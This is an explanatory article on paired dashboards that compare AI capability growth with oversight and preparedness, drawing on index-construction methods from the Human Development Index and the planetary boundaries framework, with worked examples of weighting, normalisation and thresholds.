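# Paired indicator dashboards for AI: tracking capability growth against society's safety margins

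## What a paired dashboard is and why its two sides are hard to compare

A paired indicator dashboard for artificial intelligence (AI) sets measures of what AI systems can do and how widely people use them beside measures of how well people oversee them, how prepared society is and how much harm occurs. Readers can use it to judge whether oversight and preparedness keep pace with capability. Engineers check a bridge in a similar way, by comparing the weight of the traffic (the load) with the weight the bridge can carry (its capacity). The safety margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds load. On the dashboard, measures of capability and deployment form the load side, and measures of oversight, preparedness and harm form the margin side.

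Globaïa's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online observatory with data to 1 December 2026, is a working example of a paired dashboard. Globaïa, a non-profit that turns scientific data into graphics for the public, also made the art and figures for *Planetary Health Check 2025*, by Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025), which compares the state of the planet with environmental limits known as planetary boundaries.

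An October 2026 version of Globaïa's *Faster Than Oversight* opened with eight headline numbers. Four belong to the load side: a rise from 57 to 88 per cent on benchmarks (standard tests of AI); the length of task that AI agents can finish alone, about 17 hours of a skilled person's work; the five companies that hold most of the infrastructure; and the $388 million cost of training one model. Three belong to the margin side: a count of more than 14,000 recorded incidents; the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, which rose from 5 to 10 per cent between two surveys; and a tally of ethical principles from 2017, which falls from 23 kept to none. The caption for that tally, however, says only that most of the 23 conflict with current practice. The eighth number, the ratio of spending on capability to spending on safety, combines both sides.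 Further down, a timeline places capability milestones above laws and treaties, with the comment that "the widening gap between the two tracks is the argument".

Globaïa's current ratio of AI spending to safety spending runs from about 700:1 to 1,400:1. The low end counts only private investment in AI in 2025, and the high end adds all capital spending by the big technology companies. Both ends use the same figure for safety spending, which Globaïa acknowledges is its own estimate. If the true figure were twice the estimate, the range would drop to between 350:1 and 700:1. The October version gave a range of 200:1 to 1,200:1, which also reflected doubt about whether to include the companies' own safety teams. The low end has more than tripled since then, more likely because Globaïa changed what it counts than because spending changed.

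The other weakness Globaïa admits is that its data are updated at different times. Only two series update automatically each month, and both measure capability: an index of test results from the research group Epoch AI, and the task-length measure from METR, an independent evaluator. Globaïa's staff update the rest by hand from time to time. A reader who returns after half a year may therefore see a wider gap partly because the capability data are newer. The shortage of good data on safety margins is not unique to Globaïa, and Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI in *Flying blind into the AI age*. Globaïa says it is not neutral on whether AI risk deserves attention and asks readers not to cite the observatory as a primary research source, so the observatory is of interest for its format.

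### Indicators, indices and dashboards

An indicator is a measured quantity that stands for something nobody can measure directly. For example, METR's 17-hour figure comes from software tasks that agents complete half the time, and people read it as a sign of how independently AI can work in general. For environmental statistics, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 1993) defines an indicator as a value that provides information about a phenomenon and has significance beyond the property measured.

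A dashboard shows several indicators side by side, while a composite index combines them into one number. *Recommendations of the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Report*, by Clerc, Gaini and Blanchet, describes dashboards as sets of indicators that together convey several facets of a subject, in this case economic performance and the quality of life.

Building an index takes three further steps. Normalisation puts indicators with different units on one scale. Weighting sets how much each indicator counts. Aggregation combines them using a rule such as the arithmetic mean. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the capability measures that Globaïa charts, draws on ten tests in four groups. Agentic work (tasks in which the AI takes actions as well as answering) counts for 30 per cent, general knowledge and the handling of long texts together count for another 30 per cent, and coding and scientific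 reasoning count for 20 per cent each. Under a weighted arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain in agentic work would raise the index by three points, and the same gain in coding would raise it by two.

A threshold is a value at which an indicator's reading changes meaning, for instance from safe to unsafe. The OECD's criteria for a good indicator include a threshold or reference value, because without one users cannot tell whether a number is large. For the 14,000 incidents, Globaïa does not state how many would be too many, or how many to expect given how many people use AI.

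Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. A test of whether AI agents can break into a computer network may be a leading indicator, since attackers need the ability before they can use it, while a count of successful break-ins is a lagging one. If the safety-margin side of a dashboard consists mostly of recorded harms, it will show a problem only after harm has occurred.

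The standard guide to combining indicators into a single number is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends ten steps. The builder first defines what the index should measure, selects indicators for their soundness and relevance, and fills in missing values by a documented method. The fourth step is to study statistically how the indicators move together, because two that nearly duplicate each other would count double. The builder then normalises the indicators. The sixth step is to weight and aggregate them, which includes deciding on compensability, the degree to which a good score on one indicator can make up for a bad score on another. In the seventh step, the builder varies all these choices to see how much the results depend on them. The last three steps are to trace the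 result back to the indicators that drive it, compare it with other published measures, and present it so that readers interpret it correctly.

The handbook takes no side on whether to combine indicators into a single index. Supporters argue that a single figure captures something real and attracts the attention of the press, and through the press, of policymakers. Opponents would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. For national economies, the chairs of an expert group hosted by the OECD recommended a dashboard, arguing that no single metric measures a country's health well. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) identifies a drawback of dashboards. If their builders have no theory of what the indicators jointly serve, they have no principled way to combine them later and fall back on weights chosen by convention. Its example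 is the Human Development Index, which weights its components equally on the principle that weights should be equal unless there is a reason for them to differ.

Leaving out the composite does not fully avoid the problem, because readers combine the panels by eye. In October, Globaïa plotted safety funding on a left-hand axis and capability investment on a right-hand one, both in millions of dollars but on very different scales. The relative position and steepness of the lines on such a chart depend on how the designer set the axes, which is also a form of normalisation, though an undocumented one.

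### Pressure, state and response

Environmental statisticians were reading indicators together decades before anyone did so for AI. The OECD's 1993 report arranged its indicators in a causal loop called pressure-state-response, with separate indicators for each stage. Human activities put pressure on the environment, for example through emissions, and this changes the environment's state, such as its air quality. Society responds with policies, which in turn affect the activities that caused the pressure. OECD members agreed to use this scheme or its variants as a common reference, and the European Environment Agency uses a longer version that adds driving forces before pressure and impacts after state.

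The closest precedent for a paired dashboard is a later set of indicators, listed by the OECD (2003), that measure "decoupling", the extent to which environmental pressure has separated from economic growth. A country whose economy grows while its emissions fall has decoupled the two, which can be seen only by looking at both series together.

For AI, capability and deployment are the pressure, harm is the state, and oversight, law and preparedness are the response. The margin side of a paired dashboard combines harm and response, so it needs to be read with some care, because more oversight is good but more harm is bad.

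Several problems that the OECD listed in 1993 also apply to AI dashboards. The state of the environment was often difficult or expensive to measure, so statisticians measured the pressure on it instead. A dashboard that treats test scores as dangers makes the same substitution. Response indicators had the shortest history, and they left out whatever couldn't be quantified, such as whether a country had ratified a treaty. Much of AI governance can't be quantified either. Some changes, such as a fall in greenhouse gas emissions, could count as either pressure or response. Similarly, if a company postponed a model's release for safety reasons, deployment would be lower and oversight higher than otherwise, so one decision could improve both halves of the dashboard.

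### The unit problem

Suppose a capability index rises from 100 to 200 in a year while an oversight index rises from 50 to 60. The gap between them grows from 50 to 140, so oversight seems to be falling badly behind.

But the oversight index has no natural unit. Its makers could have multiplied every score by ten, and no fact about oversight would make that choice wrong. The same two readings would then be 500 and 600, and the gap would be minus 400 at both the start and the end of the year. The gap would no longer widen, even though only the scale had changed. With a factor of 20, oversight would even appear to pull further ahead. In general, if *k* is the factor applied to the oversight scale, the gap changes over the year by 100 − 10*k*, so the choice of *k* determines whether capability or oversight appears to grow faster.

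Dividing capability by oversight works better. The ratio rises from 2 to 3.33, an increase of two thirds. On the enlarged scale it rises from 0.2 to 0.33, which is also an increase of two thirds, because the factor of ten appears in both years and cancels. Only the ratio's growth is meaningful. Its level is still arbitrary, so a ratio of 2 does not mean that capability is twice what oversight can handle.

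Even that fails when a scale has no natural zero. If we add 1,000 to every capability score, the readings become 1,100 and 1,200, and the ratio now falls from 22 to 20.

| Version of the scales | Capability | Oversight | Gap | Ratio | Growth of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 → 200 | 50 → 60 | 50 → 140 | 2 → 3.33 | +67% |
| Oversight × 10 | 100 → 200 | 500 → 600 | −400 → −400 | 0.2 → 0.33 | +67% |
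| Oversight × 20 | 100 → 200 | 1,000 → 1,200 | −900 → −1,000 | 0.1 → 0.17 | +67% |
| Capability + 1,000 | 1,100 → 1,200 | 50 → 60 | 1,050 → 1,140 | 22 → 20 | −9% |

So shifting a scale's zero can alter only the growth of a ratio, and stretching the scale can alter only the change in a gap. Which of these changes is legitimate depends on the type of scale, and the OECD handbook distinguishes three numerical types. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so only the size of the unit is arbitrary. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, both the unit and the zero are arbitrary, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An ordinal scale, such as restaurant ratings, gives only an order, so subtracting or dividing its values is meaningless.

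Globaïa's observatory uses all three kinds of scale. Task length in hours is on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that it has doubled. The Epoch index is an interval scale, set by giving two models scores of 130 and 150. The step between them is a rise of 15 per cent, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, the same step would be a rise of 67 per cent. The risk levels that AI companies assign to their own models are ordinal. Globaïa lines up three companies' levels on one ladder but concedes that no company's framework equates its levels with another's. Scales also change. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026, almost every score fell by about six points, which would have immediately narrowed any gap drawn between that index and a measure of oversight.

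Normalisation does not solve this, because every method involves choosing a unit and a zero. One common method subtracts the lowest observed value from each series and divides by the range. In the example, both series then go from 0 to 1, so the gap is zero in both years. Another method, applied to the same data, divides each series by its first value. Capability then ends at 2 and oversight at 1.2, so the gap widens from 0 to 0.8.

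On an interval scale, a change can still be compared with an earlier change on the same scale. If capability rose by 100 points this year and by 50 last year, this year's rise was twice last year's, whatever unit and zero point the scale uses. A dashboard can therefore show that capability growth is speeding up while improvement in oversight is slowing down, but it cannot show how much safety margin is left.

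Both sides must be in the same unit before one can be subtracted from the other. The *Planetary Health Check* puts carbon dioxide in the air at 423 parts per million and the boundary at 350, so the excess is 73. Converting to another unit would multiply both figures by the same factor, so the excess would still be an excess. The nearest counterpart in AI is oversight measured in hours, where one can subtract the hours people spend checking AI systems' work from the hours of checking that work requires.

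Globaïa's spending ratio also avoids the scaling problem, because both sides are measured in dollars. Subtracting one side from the other would still give only a difference in effort. Calculating a safety margin would require knowing how much safety spending a given amount of capability calls for, and the ratio does not include that figure.

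## How weights and averages decide the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known index that combines several social indicators into one number. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by national income alone. Because it has only three components and a public formula, anyone can work out how far a country's score depends on design choices, such as how to weight and average the components. Economists have disputed those choices almost from the start, and anyone who wants to combine measures of AI oversight must make the same ones.

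### From raw data to a score

The index covers health, education and income. It measures health by life expectancy at birth. Its education measure combines the years of schooling adults have had with the years a child starting school can expect. It measures income by gross national income per head, adjusted for differences in prices.

To put these on one scale, UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum for each indicator, which it calls goalposts. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, expected schooling from 0 to 18, adults' schooling from 0 to 15, and income from $100 to $75,000. Each indicator then becomes a number between 0 and 1:

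index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP calls the lower goalposts "natural zeros" because no country in the 20th century had a life expectancy below 20 and societies can subsist without formal education. The upper goalposts are targets, and some places have already passed them. Nine countries exceeded the income ceiling in 2023, and income above it adds nothing to the score. UNDP also takes the logarithm of income because each extra dollar adds less to what people can do than the one before. A rise from $1,000 to $2,000 therefore counts as much as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000.

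UNDP uses Benin as its worked example. Life expectancy was 60.8 years in 2023, so the health index is (60.8 − 20) / 65 = 0.628. Expected schooling of 10.4 years and adult schooling of 3.2 years give indices of 0.578 and 0.213, which average 0.396. Income was $3,806, so the income index is (ln 3,806 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.550.

Until 2010, UNDP combined the three indices with an arithmetic mean:

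HDI = (*H* + *E* + *I*) / 3

For Benin this gives (0.628 + 0.396 + 0.550) / 3 = 0.525. Since 2010 UNDP has used the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product:

HDI = ∛(*H* × *E* × *I*)

Benin's published score is therefore ∛(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550) = 0.515. The arithmetic mean of the same three indices is 0.525. The 2010 revision also changed some indicators and goalposts, but both figures use the same inputs, so the difference between them comes only from the choice of mean.

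UNDP made the switch so that a high score in one dimension would make up less for a low score in another. Under an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in education always offsets a loss of 0.1 in health, however bad health already is. Under a geometric mean, percentage changes offset each other instead, so a given gain counts for more in the dimension where a country is weakest. In Benin, an extra hundredth on the education index raises the HDI about 1.6 times as much as an extra hundredth on the health index. A zero in any dimension would reduce the HDI to zero.

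A difference of one hundredth can change rankings. Georgia and Brunei Darussalam are close together in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), and their order depends on which type of mean is used. The geometric means below are UNDP's published scores, and the other figures are calculated from its data.

| | Benin | Georgia | Brunei Darussalam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health index | 0.628 | 0.838 | 0.851 |
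| Education index | 0.396 | 0.890 | 0.691 |
| Income index | 0.550 | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.525 | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Geometric mean (HDI) | 0.515 | 0.844 | 0.837 |

Georgia does about equally well in all three dimensions, so its two means are almost equal. Brunei combines an income above the ceiling with much weaker schooling, so its geometric mean is a hundredth lower than its arithmetic mean. That puts Brunei below Georgia, although it would rank above Georgia on the arithmetic mean.

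All these inputs are national averages, which hide differences between people. UNDP also publishes a version of the index that lowers each dimension's score for inequality. This adjustment reduces Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437, with schooling the most unequal of the three dimensions. Even the adjusted score cannot show whether the same people lack health, schooling and income at once, because many countries have no single survey that covers all three.

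### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies an exchange rate between them, whether or not its designers chose one. For the HDI, this rate is the extra income per head that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution.

The formula gives it directly. Write *L* for life expectancy and *y* for income. A small rise in *L* increases the logarithm of the health index at a rate of 1 / (*L* − 20) per year, and a small rise in *y* increases the logarithm of the income index at a rate of 1 / (*y* × ln(*y* / 100)) per dollar. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

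value of a year of life = *y* × ln(*y* / 100) / (*L* − 20)

In Benin, an extra year of life expectancy raises the index as much as about $340 of extra income per person, or 9 per cent of average income. In Kuwait, where average income is $56,612 and life expectancy is 80.4 years, the equivalent is about $5,900, or 10.5 per cent. With an arithmetic mean and the same goalposts, a year of life would be equivalent to 10.2 per cent of income in every country below the ceiling, which is about $388 in Benin.

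Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research group, based his case against the 2010 formula mainly on this exchange rate. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, argued that most users would not notice how far the new formula had cut the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. Using data for 2008, Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, put the implied value of a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest income was only 460 times the lowest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a head and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised its HDI.

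Ravallion found the opposite problem with schooling, which the index valued at many times its economic return. The current formula still favours schooling heavily. In Benin, an extra year of adult schooling counts for as much in the index as about $1,170 of income, more than three times the figure for an extra year of life.

Zimbabwe's figure of 51 cents was so low in large part because its income was barely above the minimum goalpost then in force. The formula for the value of a year of life contains a logarithm that approaches zero as income approaches that minimum. In a country with an income of $180 and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life is worth 34 cents if the income minimum is $170 and $3.53 if it is $100. The upper goalposts for life expectancy and income do not appear in this formula. Under a geometric mean they only multiply every country's score by the same factor, so they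 matter only as ceilings. The choice of minimums, or "natural zeros", therefore matters much more than the choice of upper goalposts, and an index of AI oversight would need equally good reasons for deciding what counts as no oversight.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). Two other economists, Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi, had used Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez answered that whether a method is sound does not depend on which region it makes look better. The HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, so in his view its trade-offs are not statements about what a life is worth. The huge ratio between rich and poor countries did not surprise him either. If income and health cannot fully replace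 each other, the value of one in terms of the other has to depend on how much of each a country already has, and where income is close to zero, a little more of it makes a large difference.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, thought Rodríguez was inconsistent in calling the trade-offs irrelevant while faulting the old index for holding them constant. On a World Bank blog, Ravallion (2011) added that if UNDP really thought economic growth was the overriding issue for Zimbabwe, it should argue for that openly.

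Rodríguez is right that exchange rates must vary once the dimensions are imperfect substitutes, but this does not justify any particular rate. The choice of rate still matters to a reader who uses the HDI to decide whether a country has made progress, because it determines the answer whenever health and income move in opposite directions. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, Ravallion's preferred alternative has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. The builders of an index therefore need to check both its trade-offs and its rankings.

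### Where the weights come from

Equal weighting, as in the HDI, is the most common choice and the easiest to explain. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to propose measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), calls equal weighting "essentially arbitrary" because it treats one normalised unit of health as equal to one of education without any theory or evidence that they are equal. The report also reviews the main alternatives.

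Statistical methods derive weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries. This can help in exploring data, but a strong correlation with other indicators is not evidence that an indicator matters to anyone. The expert group objects that these methods still involve value judgements and only make them harder to see.

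Other index builders ask experts or the public to set the weights. In one method, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the average allocation sets the weights. This makes the judgements visible, but they depend on who takes part and how the organisers word the question. Others infer weights from people's preferences, using either their choices or statistical estimates of how much each part of life adds to reported satisfaction. The expert group leans towards this approach for a future headline index, but admits that usable estimates exist for only some dimensions, such as life expectancy.

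An index can also give each country the weights that suit it best, which the OECD handbook calls "benefit of the doubt". A computer picks the weights that maximise a country's score, on condition that no country would score above 1 with the same weights. With only the three countries in the table, Georgia would put all its weight on education and Brunei would put all of its on income, and both would score 1. Benin would choose health and score 0.738. No government can complain that the weights are unfair to it, but the top two are now tied and each score measures something different. If AI companies could choose their weights this way, each would presumably put its weight on the safety practice it was best at. Index builders usually limit how far the weights can move for this reason.

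An indicator's stated weight may be a poor guide to its real influence, whichever method is used. In *Ratings and rankings* (2011), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli measured influence by the correlation ratio, the share of the variation in the final score that can be predicted from a single indicator. They applied it to five indices, including the HDI and two university league tables, and found that stated and actual importance often differed widely.

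Suppose an index gives health and education half the weight each. Countries' health scores lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while their education scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the two are uncorrelated. Each indicator contributes its squared weight times its squared standard deviation to the variance of the index, or about 0.0006 for health and 0.01 for education. Education therefore accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in countries' index scores. To give both the same influence, the builder would have to weight health at 80 per cent and education at 20.

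An indicator that closely tracks the others can predict the final score well even if its own weight is zero, so the correlation ratio measures association and does not isolate what the indicator itself contributes. Paruolo and his co-authors also found that, because of correlations in the data, there is often no set of positive weights that would give every indicator its stated importance. In such cases, the index's publishers should report each indicator's influence beside its weight.

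### Ranking without averaging

The geometric mean weakens compensation but still allows it. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo, who both worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a method that does not allow it. The method compares countries in pairs and gives each country the combined weight of the indicators on which it does better, regardless of the size of its lead. It then adds up the support from these comparisons for every possible ranking of all the countries and selects the ranking with the most. This resolves cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method requires heavy computation, since even ten countries have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

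With equal weights, Brunei beats Georgia on health and income and so wins by two thirds to one third. However, its lead on health is less than one year of life expectancy, while Georgia's lead on education is large. If Georgians lived one year longer on average, the order would reverse. Judging each country by its lowest score is simpler and also rules out compensation. Georgia's lowest score is 0.806 and Brunei's is 0.691, so Georgia wins comfortably under this rule. Forbidding compensation therefore does not settle the ranking by itself.

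Pairwise comparison is useful for AI dashboards because it needs only the order of the scores, so no one has to choose goalposts. It works on ordinal scales such as risk levels, provided the levels mean the same thing for everyone. But it produces only a ranking, which cannot show whether the companies are all getting safer or all getting worse.

The handbook's seventh step, sensitivity analysis, matters because so many methods are defensible. The builder lists the uncertain choices, gives each a plausible range, and recalculates the index for thousands of combinations. This gives each country a range of ranks instead of a single rank. The builder then holds one choice fixed at a time to see how much of the spread that choice causes.

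We can try the method on the table with thousands of runs, varying education's weight evenly between 25 and 40 per cent, splitting the rest equally between health and income, and using each of the two means in half the runs. Georgia comes out ahead of Brunei in 39 per cent of the runs with the arithmetic mean and 59 per cent with the geometric mean, or about half overall. Georgia's three-rank lead in UNDP's tables therefore depends on the choice of weights and mean, whereas Benin comes last in every run. A sensitivity analysis can thus help readers judge which comparisons to trust, but it tests only the choices that the builder thought to vary, so it will not reveal that the index omits an important indicator.

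### One number or several dials

Despite these difficulties, the expert group sees reasons to combine indicators into one number. GDP is narrow, but it has succeeded because it is a single figure that people can easily communicate and compare across countries and years. The group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators but concedes that when some improve and others deteriorate, people can't tell from the dashboard whether the country is better off overall. A headline number could also attract attention, guide public debate and make governments easier to hold to account, and its builders would have to state their priorities. The HDI does attract attention, and Ravallion himself noted how closely rich and poor countries alike watch its rankings.

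Yet the group's members could not agree on a headline number, and they published two illustrations. The simpler one adjusts household income per head up if a country's inequality is below a fixed reference level and down if it is above. The broader one starts from the same adjusted income and reduces it wherever health, environmental quality or another chosen dimension falls short of a benchmark such as the median. Both keep income as the base, so the result is in a unit people know.

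The classic case for separate dials comes from the Stiglitz Commission. Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, set it up in 2008 under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to identify the limits of GDP as a measure of economic performance and social progress. *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, reproduces a passage from the commission's 2009 report that describes a car with a meter that adds the current speed to the remaining fuel. A reading of 140 could mean 100 kilometres an hour with 40 litres in the tank, or 130 kilometres an hour with 10 litres. The driver needs to know the speed and the fuel level separately to decide whether to slow down or refuel.

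The commission used the car analogy to explain why a measure of present well-being should stay separate from a measure of whether it can last. Clerc and colleagues point out that the commission still accepted that composites have their uses, and it asked statistical offices to supply the data others would need to build them. The Canadian Centre objects that the commission never explains why there should be demand for a summary number, and it considers the failure to link well-being with sustainability the report's weakest feature.

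One compromise is to let readers set the weights. Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters*, in which a member of the commission argues for dashboards, describes the OECD's Better Life Initiative. The initiative offers 11 indicators, which citizens can weight as they like to create their own index. This makes the value judgements visible, but it gives up the shared number that supporters of a headline index want for holding governments to account.

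Another way is to reverse the usual order of work. IPSP recommends starting with a theory of what the indicators are for, deriving a single number from it, and then breaking that number down into a dashboard, or several for different purposes. In the car example, adding speed to fuel makes no sense, but if the car uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres, then 40 litres will take it 500 kilometres, and at 100 kilometres an hour the driver has five hours before the tank is empty. That single number has a unit and is useful for a decision. The rate of fuel consumption makes it possible because it links speed to fuel. For AI, the corresponding figure is the one missing from Globaïa's spending ratio, and without it an average of capability and safety scores makes no more sense than the sum of speed and fuel.

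## Where planetary boundaries draw their limits

The Human Development Index can be used to compare countries, but judging whether a score is dangerously low requires a threshold. In 2009, a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström, founder of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, proposed a set of thresholds for the global environment called the planetary boundaries framework. It covers nine processes that help keep conditions on Earth stable, including the climate, the ozone layer and biodiversity. The scientists propose a limit on how far people can safely disturb each process, and they call the conditions inside all nine limits a "safe operating space" for humanity.

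### How to set a boundary

In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) set each limit by choosing a process, such as climate change, and then a control variable, their term for an indicator of the process's state. They then estimated the range of values in which dangerous change might begin, which they called the zone of uncertainty, and put the boundary at the cautious end of that zone.

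A boundary is therefore different from a tipping point, beyond which a change reinforces itself and becomes hard to reverse. Melting sea ice, for example, exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. A tipping point exists whether or not anyone knows about it, but people choose where to put a boundary. Rockström and colleagues wrote that choosing a safe distance involves "normative judgments" about how societies deal with risk.

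Suppose a lake has a tipping point at an unknown level of pollution, equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. At 125 units, the chance that pollution has passed the tipping point is one in four. A limit of 100 reduces that chance to zero, which is a good reason to choose it. Now suppose the lake has no tipping point and each extra unit of pollution kills the same number of fish. Nothing special happens at 100 units, so whether to set the limit there depends only on how many dead fish people will accept.

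The limit for carbon dioxide resembles the case with a tipping point. Geological data suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until atmospheric carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues therefore took 350 to 550 ppm as the zone in which the large polar ice sheets might eventually disappear, and set the boundary at 350 ppm, when the actual level was 387 ppm.

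They added that this boundary would very probably also keep warming below 2°C, the limit then gaining support in climate negotiations. This is easy to check. Climate sensitivity, *S*, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If *C* is the concentration and the pre-industrial level was 280 ppm, then

warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

Climate models give an *S* of about 3°C, and slow effects such as shrinking ice sheets raise it to about 6°C. At 350 ppm, the eventual warming is 1.0°C with the lower figure and 1.9°C with the higher. At 450 ppm, it is 2.1°C or 4.1°C. The 350 ppm boundary would fail this test only if *S* were above 6.2°C, which was possible because estimates that included slow effects ran up to 8°C.

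The limit on extinctions has a much weaker basis. Its control variable is the number of species that die out each year per million species, and the boundary is 10. At that rate, a group of 10,000 species would lose one every ten years. Steffen, Richardson and colleagues wrote in *Planetary boundaries* (2015) that, ideally, genetic variety should disappear no faster than evolution produced it during the Holocene, the stable period that began about 11,700 years ago. Nobody knows that rate, so they started from the natural background rate of extinction, about 1, and raised it to 10 to allow for uncertainty. They kept 1 as an aspirational goal.

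Uncertainty thus lowered the carbon dioxide limit from 450 to 350 but raised the extinction limit from 1 to 10. Steffen and colleagues acknowledged that no one knows what level or type of biodiversity loss might set off irreversible change, so there is no evidence that 10 is below any dangerous threshold. The 2009 paper also gives an ethical reason for the extinction limit, that a massive loss of biodiversity is unacceptable, which no measurement could confirm or refute.

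The limits also depend on one another. Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that humanity respects the other eight, but they estimated that it had already crossed three. The limits may therefore be too loose under actual conditions.

### From three crossed to seven

By 2009, humanity had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The count rose to four in the 2015 version. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*, scientists first assessed all nine in 2023 and found that humanity had crossed six. In the *Planetary Health Check 2025*, Sakschewski and colleagues raised the count to seven: climate change, biosphere integrity, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, synthetic substances and ocean acidification. The count is still seven in the 2026 edition, and Thompson (2026) reports in *9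 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* that all seven are at their worst recorded values.

This rise reflects changes in measurement as well as environmental damage. In 2009 the land-use boundary limited the share of land under crops, and humanity was within it. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues replaced it with the share of original forest still standing. The minimum was 75 per cent and only 62 per cent remained, so land use was counted as crossed. For fresh water, they estimated that people consumed about 2,600 cubic kilometres a year, well below the limit of 4,000. The 2025 edition instead measures the share of the world's land with disturbed river flow and the share with disturbed soil moisture. Each is about 22 per cent, above limits of 12 to 13 per cent.

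Ocean acidification was the closest case. Its control variable is the saturation of seawater with aragonite, a mineral from which corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells. Saturation falls as the water becomes more acidic, and the boundary is 80 per cent of the pre-industrial level. In 2009 researchers estimated that level at 3.44, which set the limit at 2.75. By 2025 they had revised the estimate to 3.57, which raised the limit to 2.86. The 2025 reading of 2.84 breached the boundary only because of this revision, although the new baseline is probably better and acidity is certainly rising.

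Readings change in the same way. The 2025 edition put the remaining forest at 59 per cent, while Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an interactive version of the 2026 data, shows 64 per cent. Forests cannot have grown back that much in a year, so the researchers have presumably re-estimated the whole series. Anyone who compared the two editions without recalculating the earlier values would conclude that forests were recovering.

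### Nine limits and no total

The framework does not combine the nine boundaries into a single score, so a healthy ozone layer cannot make up for too much nitrogen. The headline figure, "seven of nine", counts breached boundaries regardless of how large each breach is.

Sakschewski and colleagues come closer to a composite when they judge the planet as a whole to be at the upper end of the danger zone. They support this verdict with a chart of the spread and median of all 13 control variables. The table gives their figures for 2025. The last column, calculated from these figures, rescales each reading so that 0 is the boundary and 1 is the high-risk line, the far end of the zone of uncertainty. Negative numbers are inside the boundary.

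| Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 reading | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 423 | 0.73 |
| Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.97 | 3.9 |
| Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 | 1 or more |
| Plant growth that people appropriate (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Original forest remaining (%) | 75 | 54 | 59 | 0.76 |
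| Land with disturbed river flow (%) | 12.9 | 50 | 22.6 | 0.26 |
| Land with disturbed soil moisture (%) | 12.4 | 50 | 22.0 | 0.26 |
| Phosphorus applied to cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | 5.2 |
| Aragonite saturation | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 0.18 |
| Aerosol difference between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.25 |
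| Ozone (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 | −0.62 |
| Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing (%) | 0 | none | no figure, but above 0 | high risk |

The median reading is 0.76, for forests, which fits the researchers' verdict. But a median depends only on the order of the readings, so it would stay the same even if nitrogen use doubled.

Climate change has two control variables. Carbon dioxide is still short of the high-risk line, but radiative forcing, the extra heat that all human influences together trap, is far beyond it. Steffen and colleagues consider forcing the more fundamental of the two. In 2015 they narrowed the carbon dioxide zone from 350–550 ppm to 350–450 ppm because of new evidence. A concentration of 423 ppm scores 0.73 on the new zone but would score 0.37 on the old one. This is the normalisation problem again, since the score depends on the width of the zone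 as well as the concentration.

### Objections and replies

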